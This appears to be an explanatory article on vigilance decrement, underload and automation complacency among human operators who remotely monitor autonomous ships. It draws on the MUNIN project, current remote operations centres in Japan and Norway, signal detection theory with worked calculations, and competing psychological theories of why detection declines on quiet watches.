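# Vigilance decrement and underload in the remote monitoring of autonomous ships

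## What does a remote ship operator do on a quiet shift?

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its functions, such as steering and avoiding collisions, without a person acting. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. People still supervise these ships, and some now do so from a remote operations centre, a room, usually ashore, where a remote operator watches one or more ships on screens and can take control of them. When the automation is good, the operator may go many shifts without seeing a problem. Research since the 1940s has found that people who watch for rare signals catch fewer of them, or respond more slowly, as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. How much it should worry a shipping company depends partly on what the operator does during a shift.

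### Two centres at work

Japan had four autonomous ships in commercial service by the end of March 2026, according to *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) by The Nippon Foundation, which finances the national programme behind them. The foundation rates their automation at "Level 4", a term it borrows from cars, meaning the ship can navigate without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. The automation on one of them, the container ship Genbu, covers both the bridge and the engine department. Cameras and radar feed its navigation system, and it can dock and undock automatically, which The Nippon Foundation (2026) counts among the hardest parts of a voyage.

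Two shore centres support the Japanese ships. The permanent one is in Nishinomiya. According to The Nippon Foundation's *Fleet Operation Center Completed to Provide Remote Navigation Support* (2024), its operators watch several ships at once from a fleet monitoring booth. If one ship needs closer help, a navigation officer or an engineer supports only that ship from a separate booth. The centre also has a table for approving voyage plans and a lounge for breaks.

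Massterly, a company owned jointly by the maritime technology firm Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, is moving jobs ashore one at a time to its centre in Horten, Norway, starting with the chief engineer. Kongsberg describes a desk from which the engineer can monitor and control the power management, ballast water systems and deck machinery of three electric vessels: the container ship Yara Birkeland and two barges, Marit and Therese. Massterly won approval to run one ship this way in July 2025 and two in October, and began a three-ship trial in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The navigator should move ashore next, and then the captain. For now, Marit still carries two people who can take control, as the research institute SINTEF notes in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*.

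The displays in Norway are designed to let one crew watch many ships. In normal operation, SINTEF explains, the shore crew sees only the most critical information. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give a full picture of that ship. If several ships have trouble at once, a second shore crew takes over some of them. Massterly and Kongsberg are also working on "traffic light" displays that need little attention. In *Greener, smarter and safer shipping through autonomy*, an earlier set of Massterly slides, Holm similarly distinguished a "high attention view" for handling a single vessel from a "low attention view" for supervising a fleet.

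Holm's slides also show who or what replaces each role on a traditional bridge. The shore supervisor replaces the master, and the operator replaces the officer of the watch. Automation replaces both the helmsman and the lookout, whose only duty was to watch and listen. No person now has that as their only job, so noticing whatever the sensors miss falls to an operator whose display leaves most things out.

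A person is still needed mostly when something goes wrong. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, expects operators to supervise the automation and to step in during malfunctions and emergencies. The industry body Maritime UK (2023) lists such emergencies in its competence tables for shore staff: loss of steering, propulsion or navigation equipment, a dragging anchor, fire, flooding, grounding, collision and piracy. On a quiet shift none of these happens, so the operator does the remaining tasks on Holm's list, which are planning, maintenance, communication and monitoring.

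Talking with the crews may matter more to operators than it seems to. The Massterly technician who took the first three-ship shift told Workboat365 that the dialogue with the crews made the job work, and that "otherwise it would be quite lonely here". Those conversations will stop when the crews come ashore, and operators of small uncrewed survey vessels already work without them. At a centre that opened in Singapore in September 2026, certified master mariners keep a continuous watch over such vessels, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026). But survey work brings a steady stream of data to check, and survey specialists work in the same room. A cargo ship on a long passage offers nothing similar. None of the centres described here yet runs a fleet of cargo ships with empty bridges, so truly quiet shifts are still largely a prediction.

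### The MUNIN plan: six ships to an operator

From 2012 to 2015, the European Union co-funded MUNIN, a project that designed an uncrewed bulk carrier for ocean passages and its shore control centre. *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014) set out the staffing for a centre overseeing 100 vessels. Each operator would be responsible for six, and every 30 vessels would share a supervisor, a captain, an engineer and a relief operator.

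The ship would run in one of several modes. In "autonomous execution", the main mode, it follows its voyage plan and sends periodic updates. Rødseth assigns the shore centre only one activity in this mode, monitoring the ship's status. In "autonomous control", the ship changes its own plan to deal with a known kind of event, and the shore centre may have to acknowledge the change. In "remote control", the operator steers. If communication fails, the ship enters a "fail to safe" mode and keeps itself out of danger while the people ashore plan a recovery.

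In *Final Report Shore Control Centre*, MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) describe a control centre where each operator would have six screens and, for every ship, a dashboard of nine panels covering matters such as sailing, observations and security. A green flag on top of a panel means all values are within their limits, yellow means something needs the operator's attention but perhaps no action, and red means the operator must investigate and act at once. The system raises a yellow or red flag only when a value crosses a preset threshold and the ship's own controller cannot correct it. MacKinnon and colleagues write that if all goes to plan, the operator "does nothing but monitor the whole day". They name too little mental load as a cause of lapses and errors.

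The designers' idea for keeping operators engaged was a regular round of checks. According to *Remote Operation Centres for Autonomous Ships*, an online digest of papers by Thomas Porathe, who worked on MUNIN, the operator would spend about ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its progress, the traffic, the weather and the state of its systems, and would return to it about once an hour. With six ships, these checks fill the hour, so the operator has no long passive periods between them and moves from one uneventful dashboard to the next. Each ship goes about fifty minutes without a close look. It is unclear whether a person would keep up this routine for a whole shift.

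MacKinnon and colleagues report that the MUNIN trials gave no reason to reject the six-ship hypothesis when one ship at a time had a problem, and that a test with two simultaneous events was inconclusive. Every scenario gave the participants something to do, such as responding to a ship that failed to give way, dealing with a faulty injection pump or embarking a pilot. The trials did not include a long watch on which nothing happened, so they cannot show whether one operator can watch six ships well in the sixth hour.

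### A ship drifts off its route

In a hypothetical case, an operator begins an eight-hour watch over six uncrewed cargo ships in open water. Four hours in, the satellite positioning on one ship develops a small error, which grows by 200 metres every hour. The autopilot keeps the reported position on the planned line, so the ship drifts off the line at the same rate. Because the reported position still matches the plan, no value crosses a threshold and all nine flags stay green.

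Six hours into the watch, the ship is 400 metres off its route. Two hours further along, a shoal lies 800 metres to that side. The operator's screens already show the error. The radar echo of a nearby island no longer lines up with the island on the chart, and the depth under the keel no longer matches the charted depth. If she keeps to the hourly round, she will check this ship about twice more before it reaches the shoal. Correcting the course would take her a minute, but she has to notice the error first.

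That makes this a takeover, in which the operator notices a problem and takes control. In a handover, the automation detects the problem and passes control to the operator. The MUNIN flags and the Norwegian alerts both produce handovers. If the position error had jumped by a kilometre in one second, software that compares each position with the last would have raised a red flag, alerting the operator even if her attention had declined since breakfast. The case for continuous watching rests on problems that don't trigger an alarm, because an operator who only had to respond to handovers could just as well be on call in the next room.

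In the MUNIN trials, reported in *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) put four master mariners and an engineer through five scenarios over two days. In some scenarios, no alarm came when one should have. Some of the prototype's software modules were still in development, so the trials provide little evidence of how often a 2026 system would miss an alarm. They do show that when an alarm is missed, the operator has to notice the problem without it.

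A handover is no guarantee either. One operator in the same trials missed an alarm while juggling several tasks, and a participant remarked that "if there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". A louder alarm can fix that, but giving the operator enough time to respond is harder. Porathe, in a 2021 conference paper excerpted in the shipping magazine Hansa, describes a dispute between engineers and human-factors researchers over whether an operator should need six seconds or six minutes to take charge. Engineers want the interval short so that they can leave more problems to the human. Human-factors researchers point out that the operator first has to work out what is happening. The dispute is about the time after an alarm, but in the drifting-ship case the problem goes unnoticed for two hours.

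### What might go wrong at hour six

Suppose the operator opens the drifting ship's dashboard, looks at the radar and the chart, and moves on to the next ship without noticing the drift. This could happen for several different reasons, but people in the industry tend to call all of them "losing concentration".

Vigilance is keeping attention on a task over a long period to detect rare, unpredictable signals. Comparing the radar with the chart, ship after ship, is a vigilance task. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detections, or a slowing of responses, the longer the task continues. Establishing it requires comparing performance early and late in the watch. A single miss at hour six is not enough, because the operator might have missed the same mismatch in the first hour, perhaps because a gap of 400 metres is hard to see at the scale of her chart.

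Underload is a level of task demand so low that performance or readiness suffers. Porathe, in the paper that Hansa excerpted, thinks it is a greater risk than overload once the automation is mature and operators watch well-functioning ships week after week. Passive fatigue is the tiredness and disengagement that operators feel from monitoring with little to do. An operator may feel worn out six hours into a shift although she has hardly touched a control. Someone who had spent that time steering through heavy traffic would also be tired, but from effort, and might need a different remedy.

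Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. For example, the radar has matched the chart on every visit for months, so today the operator skips the comparison. This can happen to someone wide awake in the first ten minutes of a watch, because it depends on the system's long good record rather than on time on task. It is also partly reasonable, since an operator who always checked everything would have no time for six ships. How much checking the possible failures warrant is hard to judge when there have been so few of them.

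Suppose she does notice, half an hour before the shoal. She may still be out of the loop, meaning that she has lost track of what the automated system is doing and so is slow or wrong when taking over. She does not know when the position became wrong or which instrument to trust, and if she believes the wrong one she may steer towards the shoal. Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, treats this as the central difficulty of the job, because the call for help comes after "long periods of perfectly working automation". A broken data link can also leave an attentive operator out of the loop, since the ship keeps making decisions that her screens do not show. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, ranks total loss of the connection as a critical concern for remotely navigated inland vessels.

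These conditions are all different from sleepiness, which comes from lost sleep or the time of day. An operator who slept three hours may nod off at the start of a watch, even a busy one. The operator in the example could have slept for eight hours and be working in daylight, and still be prone to every failure described above. MacKinnon and colleagues raise the idea of a chain of centres around the globe that would pass each ship along so that whoever had control was always working in daylight. This would reduce sleepiness a good deal but not underload, because daylight doesn't give the operator more to do.

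Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018), in *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center*, likewise separate fatigue from boredom. They expect shore work to ease the sleep loss and fatigue that trouble crews at sea, but list boredom among four factors that the literature repeatedly names as risks of the move ashore. The net effect on attention could be positive or negative. On a real watch, an operator at four in the morning, on the third night shift in a row, may be sleepy, underloaded and complacent at once, and a missed radar echo looks the same whichever caused it. To tell these causes apart, researchers need many signals spread throughout the watch and a record of each observer's sleep.

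## How is a decline in detection measured, and how large is it?

Norman Mackworth ran the first systematic experiments on the decline in detection in the 1940s, and most later vigilance research descends from them. During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more of the small radar blips they missed, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. He also had to work out how long a radar shift should last, which is close to what a shipping company would want to know today.

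### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, in equal steps, one every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal that the participant had to report. Some participants watched for two hours without a break, some for one hour, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

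In the two-hour session, detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Other laboratories soon found similar curves. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, redraw three of them, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Observers in the best group detected about 85% of signals at the start and about 75% after two hours. The other two groups began at around 70% and ended just above 50%. Their low detection rate at the start is a separate problem from the decline.

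Mackworth also found that performance returned to its starting level after a half-hour break. In another version, participants were waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detections then rose sharply. But warning participants that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone, and to expect more signals, made no difference. People who recover after one phone call probably haven't lost the ability to see a skipped step. Counting misses can't confirm this, though, because it leaves out how often people report signals that aren't there.

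### Separating sensitivity from reluctance to report

An operator who reports fewer problems late in a watch may have become worse at spotting them, or may spot them as well as ever but want more evidence before reporting them. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, uses false reports to distinguish the two explanations.

The operator in the drifting-ship example compares each ship's radar picture with the chart. A hit is a real mismatch that she reports, and a miss is one she doesn't report. A false alarm is a report of a mismatch when the ship's position is sound. The hit rate, H, is the share of real mismatches that she reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound positions that she reports as mismatches.

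The theory assumes that every check gives her some evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies even when nothing is wrong, for example because of radar clutter. Over many checks, the evidence from sound positions forms a bell curve, and the evidence from real mismatches forms another of the same width, centred higher. She reports a problem whenever the evidence passes a cut-off.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the distance of her cut-off above the midpoint between the centres. Nobody can observe the curves or the cut-off directly, but H and F are enough to calculate both measures:

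d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the value that has that proportion of a standard bell curve's area below it. The curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half its area lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below 1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and because the curve is symmetric, z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from placing the centre of the sound-position curve at 0 and the cut-off at k. False alarms are the part of that curve above k, so z(F) = −k. The mismatch curve has its centre at d′, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k and leaves d′. The midpoint between the curves is at d′/2, and the cut-off's distance from it, k − d′/2, equals the formula for c.

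Suppose that early in her watches the operator reports 85% of real mismatches and 5% of sound positions. Since z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.05) is −1.64, her d′ is 2.68 and her c is 0.30. By the end of the watch her hit rate has fallen to 70%. What this means depends on her false alarms:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| End of watch, false alarms down | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
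| End of watch, false alarms unchanged | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |

If her false alarms have dropped to 2%, she has mainly become more reluctant to report. With her sensitivity unchanged at 2.68, the stricter cut-off would have lowered her hit rate to about 73%. If her false alarms are still at 5%, her sensitivity has fallen by about a fifth. Her c is also higher in this case, although she reports sound positions as often as before. It rises because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when the curves draw closer together. A rise in c is therefore weak evidence of reluctance unless false alarms have also fallen.

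The two cases need different remedies. If her manager persuaded the reluctant operator to report doubtful cases until her hit rate was back at 85%, her false alarms would rise to about 6%, roughly where they began. If the operator with reduced sensitivity did the same, her false alarms would rise to about 13%. In a thousand checks of sound positions, she would make about 130 needless reports instead of about 60, and the people who follow them up might stop taking them seriously. A display that makes mismatches easier to see, such as the radar picture laid over the chart, would help her more, as would having someone relieve her.

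### Which tasks reduce sensitivity?

The first studies to apply the theory had conflicting results. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments by Broadbent and Gregory in 1963 and 1965 in which d′ did not fall during a watch, but observers became less willing to report signals. In 1963 Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear fall in d′ when observers watched for occasional pauses in a continuously moving clock hand. In 1977 the psychologist John Swets, one of the theory's developers, reviewed dozens of studies and found that observers nearly always became stricter about what they would report. Sensitivity fell much less often, and where the fall was statistically significant it was about 20%, similar to the last row of the table.

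Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when a task presents events quickly and makes the observer compare each one with a standard held in memory. Researchers call a task that requires this comparison a successive task. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once.

Parasuraman tested the rule with sounds in 1979. Listeners heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute, over three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, they heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in some of them. In the successive task, they heard tones and had to detect the slightly louder ones, so they had to remember how loud the normal tone was. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and rate. Sensitivity declined only in the successive task at the faster rate.

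Parasuraman's rule turned out to be too simple. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. (They divided each change in sensitivity by a measure of the statistical noise in that experiment so that they could compare different tasks, so 0.71 is not the fall in d′ itself.) Parasuraman would have expected a loss in fast successive tasks with simple sights or sounds, and these averaged 0.72. He would have expected no loss in slow simultaneous tasks of the same kind, but these averaged 0.91. The 0.91 comes from only seven conditions, so it deserves less weight, but fast simultaneous tasks also showed losses, and there were 60 conditions of that kind.

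The speed of events did matter for successive judgements of physical features such as brightness or loudness. For these, See and colleagues' model predicted almost no loss of sensitivity at the slowest rates and an effect of about 1.0 at the fastest. A remote operator works far more slowly than any of Parasuraman's listeners, opening a new dashboard only about every ten minutes on the MUNIN round. If the pattern holds at such low rates, her main problem should be reluctance to report. Memory could still make her job harder, because noticing that a ship has crept sideways since her last visit means remembering where it was an hour ago. Comparing a radar echo with the chart beside it is a simultaneous task and doesn't require this.

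The decline in detection also depends on how long the signal lasts. The skip in Mackworth's clock lasted only a moment, whereas the radar echo in the drifting-ship case stays in the wrong place for hours. In a 1971 review of the evidence, Broadbent concluded that detections do not decline when the signal remains in view. But observers also respond more slowly as a watch goes on, and an operator who finds the error an hour late may find it after the ship has reached the shoal. For this kind of signal, the delay before detection is therefore a more useful measure than the share detected.

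The evidence on watching several displays is contradictory. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Jerison in which observers monitored three displays and their performance declined from the first signal. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources, some for several hours, and showed little or no decline, but their performance was far from perfect throughout. An operator with six ships might also perform steadily all day and still miss too much, and a company that looked only for a decline would not notice the problem.

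### When signals and false alarms are rare

Many of the sensitivity losses in this literature may not be real, because observers in vigilance experiments often make hardly any false alarms. Thomson and colleagues pointed out that when such an observer becomes more reluctant to report, her hits fall but her false alarms, already near zero, have little room to fall. This looks like the loss of sensitivity in the last row of the table, although only her criterion has changed.

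To test this, the researchers asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, some named creatures without four legs, which were much easier to report by mistake than objects were. Under the usual analysis, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity over time. When the researchers left out the objects and compared responses to four-legged animals with responses to the similar creatures, the loss disappeared but the change in criterion remained.

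Klein and Feltmate accept that this problem can produce false findings, but they object that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older research, including experiments designed to produce enough false alarms. They want the studies of task type repeated with methods that avoid the problem. Until then, it seems fair to treat the 0.71 average with suspicion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, likewise warn that commonly used tasks yield too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity and criterion reliably.

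If an observer makes no false alarms, the formula gives no finite d′, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually correct for this by adding 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of sound checks. With 100 sound checks and no false alarms, the corrected z(F) is −2.58. With 1,000 sound checks it is −3.29. The operator's estimated d′ is about 0.7 higher in the second case only because she made more checks, and this difference is larger than the entire loss of sensitivity in the worked example.

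Rare signals also make a decline harder to measure, because the hit rate rests on very few cases. Signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events in laboratory research, according to Grier, Warm and colleagues in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. In their experiment, students inspected pictures of electronic parts, 20 a minute for 50 minutes, and 10 parts in each ten-minute period were faulty. If one student's hit rate fell from 85% to 70%, that would mean missing only one or two more faulty parts, which could easily be chance. The researchers could detect a decline because they averaged over dozens of students.

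A remote operations centre would struggle to measure this decline using real events. By a standard statistical calculation, telling an 85% hit rate from a 70% one takes about 120 signals from early in the watch and another 120 from late in it. If real mismatches that trigger no alarm occurred once a month, collecting all 240 would take twenty years. The centre would also have to find out about every mismatch its operators missed. In practice it would have to use simulated faults, but operators who meet a fault every few minutes in a simulator are doing a different job from operators on a real watch.

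### Lapses of attention

Signal detection theory assumes that the observer is always looking. Someone who is daydreaming or facing the wrong screen makes neither hits nor false alarms, which distorts the calculated d′ and c. Suppose the operator in the worked example performs as well as ever when she pays attention, but late in the watch she is inattentive during a fifth of her checks. Her hit rate drops from 85% to 68% and her false-alarm rate from 5% to 4%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.22 and a c of 0.64, so she appears less sensitive and more reluctant to report a signal, although neither her sensitivity nor her criterion has changed.

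McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated lapses from the other two changes by varying the strength of the signal. Plotting how often people report a signal against its strength gives an S-shaped curve. When people become more reluctant to report, the curve shifts towards stronger signals. When they lose sensitivity, the curve becomes less steep, because they distinguish less well between signals of similar strength. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who isn't attending misses even an obvious signal.

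McCarley and Yamani compared the curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task. They found more lapses, a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity. Later work has supported the first two changes better than the third. In an online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021) compared the first and last four minutes. They found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but the evidence for a loss of sensitivity was only "anecdotal", meaning that it barely favoured one side. In a preregistered study, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that criterion shifts and lapses accounted for most of the decline.

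McCarley was an author of both replications, so a result from another group is useful. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a commentary on the original study, applied the same approach to existing data from 553 people who had done a different task. An earlier analysis of those data had shown a highly significant loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate report that when the analysis allowed for lapses, it found evidence of lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity.

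When someone detects fewer signals late in a watch, the most likely reasons are that they have become more reluctant to report what they see or have stopped looking for a while. Loss of sensitivity may still matter in fast tasks that burden memory. Encouraging a ship operator to report doubtful cases might help with reluctance. Neither that nor a clearer display would help during a lapse in attention, unless the display could also draw the operator's attention back.

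### How soon does the decline begin?

Most of the decline in detection comes early. In a 1974 review of vigilance studies, Teichner found that the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes. Hemmerich and colleagues also describe a steep early drop followed by a plateau or a gentler slope. Shortening an operator's watch from eight hours to four would therefore leave most of this decline in place, although it might help with tiredness.

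Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a recent review of occupational research that found performance worsening within 5 to 15 minutes in fields including health care, nuclear power and air traffic control. They add that time on task often accounted for more than 70% of the variation in performance. That figure is a partial eta squared, which normally leaves out stable differences between people when researchers test the same people repeatedly, so it can be very large even when the drop is modest. In the standard version of Grier and colleagues' inspection task, time on watch accounted for about 10% of the variation by a more conservative measure, and the decline was still statistically clear.

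It is also unclear whether a drop over five minutes and a drop over an hour are the same phenomenon. Shalev treats this as open because researchers now often produce quick declines by making a task harder, whereas Mackworth's task was easy and dull. Remote monitoring of a reliable ship is more like Mackworth's task, so there is reason to give the half-hour figures more weight than the five-minute ones.

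These curves are group averages. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual performance rarely follows the smooth early drop seen in the averages, and that some studies find no decline at all. One operator may have several bad minutes early in a watch and recover, while another holds steady for an hour and then loses focus. A company that scheduled reliefs by the average curve would replace some operators who were still watching well and leave others at the screen after their attention had lapsed.

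## Why does detection decline when little happens?

Psychologists disagree about whether an operator on a quiet watch has too little to do or too much. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) that, after more than 75 years of research, no single theory fully explains the decline in detection. The disagreement matters to a shipping company because some theories imply that giving the operator an extra job would help, while others imply that it would do harm.

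### Falling arousal

Arousal is the body's general readiness to react, which ranges from sleep to agitation. Some early theorists proposed that a dull task lowers it. They thought repetition reduced the activity in the brainstem and thalamus that people need to pick signals out of a stream of information (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*).

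The best evidence that arousal affects detection comes from stimulants. Mackworth found that amphetamine reduced the decline, and Sharpe and colleagues cite more recent work in which caffeine and modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, reduced it substantially without eliminating it. But improvement on a drug doesn't prove that low arousal caused the decline. Heart rate and skin conductance do not reliably follow performance, though pupil size follows it more closely. In *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021), Chong and Baldwin describe experiments in which smaller pupils accompanied poorer performance and more thoughts unrelated to the task.

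If falling arousal is the cause, the detection performance of the operator watching six ships should decline on any dull watch, however easy the checks are, and most at night. Coffee or a brisk walk should help her, even though neither changes the task. Falling arousal less easily explains why people who have just finished a vigilance task describe it as hard work.

### Mindless responding

In 1997 Robertson and colleagues proposed that people can stop paying attention without becoming less alert. When a task is repetitive and signals are far apart, people carry on by habit. The operator would still be alert, but would open each dashboard, see nine green flags and move on without comparing the radar with the chart.

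Robertson's group designed a task in which participants pressed a key for every ordinary event and held back when they saw a signal, so that pressing became automatic. People who described themselves as absent-minded in daily life did worse at it than others. In an earlier study that used a traditional vigilance task, absent-minded people had done as well as others, although they found the task more demanding.

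To test the theory, Grier and colleagues reasoned that if mindlessness means withdrawing effort, a task that encourages it should feel easier. They gave 64 students the 50-minute inspection task with pictures of electronic parts. Half pressed a key for each faulty part, as in a traditional task, and half pressed it for each good part but not for faulty ones. Afterwards, 16 students in each group rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The other 16 in each group completed a stress questionnaire before and after the task. For comparison, another 64 students sorted playing cards by suit for four minutes.

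Detections fell in both inspection groups, but less in the group that pressed for good parts, which also made more false alarms (15.8% against 3.0%). The two groups rated their workload almost identically, with averages near the upper end of the scale, while the card sorters' average was near the lower end. Both inspection groups also finished more distressed and less engaged than the card sorters. Their worries about their performance rose from 0.20 standard deviations below the average of a large British sample to 0.56 above it.

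People who are worrying about their performance have not switched off altogether, so these results count against a strong version of the mindlessness theory. They are weaker evidence against occasional lapses. The students rated their workload only once, at the end, and a person may find a watch exhausting because her mind keeps drifting and she has to keep bringing it back. The comparison was also uneven, since the card sorting lasted only four minutes. The inspectors had handed over their wristwatches and phones and did not know when the task would end, which may itself have been stressful.

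### Do attentional resources run out?

Guidetti and colleagues consider resource theory, which treats attention as a supply that runs down, the best-supported explanation. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009) write in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* that continuous watching uses up mental resources faster than the observer can replace them. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that resource theorists mean the capacity for specific kinds of executive processing, not willpower, and that they link this capacity closely to working memory.

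Much of the evidence comes from ultrasound sensors placed on the side of the head, which measure how fast blood flows through the main artery to that half of the brain. In a 1998 experiment that Warm and colleagues describe, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes, looking for small differences in length. Their detections and blood flow fell together. Blood flow stayed level in people who looked at the same lines with nothing to detect, so sitting in front of a dull screen does not explain the fall.

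In another experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues had observers watch a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes and report aircraft on collision courses. Some observers heard a recorded voice say "look" shortly before a signal was due. Detections did not decline when this cue was perfectly reliable. They declined when it was 80% reliable, more when it was 40% reliable, and most when there was no cue. Warm and colleagues explain that people with perfect cues could save their resources between signals, while everyone else had to keep watching.

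On this theory, an operator who could trust her alarms completely would need to attend only to handovers, and her detection should not decline. If she knows that alarms sometimes fail, she has to keep checking the ships herself, which would tire her over the shift.

The blood-flow evidence is mixed. In the cueing experiment, blood flow matched detections only in the right half of the brain and only when the aircraft were faint. Otherwise it fell regardless of the cue. In a 12-minute task, detections declined while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level, possibly because the task was too short. Chong and Baldwin raise the more basic objection that delivering blood is not the same as using energy. The brain's total energy use hardly changes when someone starts a task, and local blood flow changes by 5% or less. A fall in blood flow could therefore mean that observers were putting in less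 effort rather than running out of a mental resource.

Two findings from the previous section also count against depletion. Mackworth's participants detected sharply more signals after a single telephone message, which is odd if they had exhausted a resource that only rest could restore. Depletion should also appear as a loss of sensitivity, but recent studies have found better evidence for lapses and for reluctance to report. This link between depletion and sensitivity is central to the dispute that Fraulini et al. (2017) join in their reply to Thomson and colleagues. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (2020) adds that depletion doesn't explain why people's minds wander during undemanding monitoring.

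### Losing control of attention

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, tried to explain both mind-wandering and the effort of sustaining attention. Guidetti and colleagues summarise the theory as follows. People have a fixed amount of attention, which does not run out. Their minds naturally drift towards their own concerns, so keeping attention on a task takes deliberate control. That control weakens as the task goes on, and more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Performance suffers only when too little attention is left for the task.

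An operator could therefore daydream for much of a watch and still notice a red flag, because noticing it takes little attention. She would be more likely to miss the drifting ship, which she can find only by comparing the radar with the chart. Late in the watch, she might look straight at the mismatch and not notice it because she is thinking about something else.

People report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, the reverse of what depletion theorists would expect if daydreaming draws on the same shrinking supply. The claim that control weakens is harder to test. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* examined data from 617 people who had done a task that measures vigilance and executive control, and found that both declined. But Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as relatively small, and another study found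 no loss of control over time. Seli et al. (2018) found that people adjust how much their minds wander when they expect a task's demands to change. Some daydreaming is therefore a choice about when attention is needed, not a failure of control.

The opportunity-cost model gives such choices a larger role. Its proponents argue that people continually weigh the value of staying on a task against that of doing or thinking about something else, usually without being aware of it. After five hours of green flags, another look at the dashboard seems to offer little, and the operator's attention goes elsewhere. On this view, she could still do the job but has judged, probably without realizing it, that it isn't worth the effort.

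Motivation affects the decline. In two studies reported in *Inattention over time-on-task*, people turned to other media more and performed worse as a memory task went on, but both changes were smaller in people who had received motivating instructions. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that regular feedback also reduced the decline, in combination with cognitive ability. Such effects may not last long enough to help operators, who must stay motivated through months of uneventful shifts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which rewards improved vigilance only briefly.

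### Does capacity shrink to fit the work?

Young and Stanton proposed that a person's attentional capacity "shrinks to accommodate reductions in mental workload". An operator who has been watching ships run normally would then have less attention to give when one suddenly requires her intervention, even if she is rested and willing.

Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, tested this in a driving simulator with four levels of automation. They measured workload by giving drivers a second task and estimated attentional capacity from eye movements. Some levels of automation clearly reduced workload, and estimated capacity fell with it. The estimate is indirect, though, so it may be hard to tell a relaxed driver from one whose capacity has shrunk. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (2017) used brain responses instead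 and, as its title indicates, also found reduced attention.

Unlike the others, this proposal gives time only a small role. Capacity should fall when demand falls, so even a fresh operator could be at a disadvantage early in her shift. The theory is therefore better suited to explaining a poor takeover than a gradual decline in detection. *In search of the redline* (Young, 2021) has since suggested that the theory, and perhaps underload in general, may apply only to automation. This would limit it as a general theory of attention, but it could still apply to remote operators, who work with automation all day.

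### How a quiet watch can be hard work

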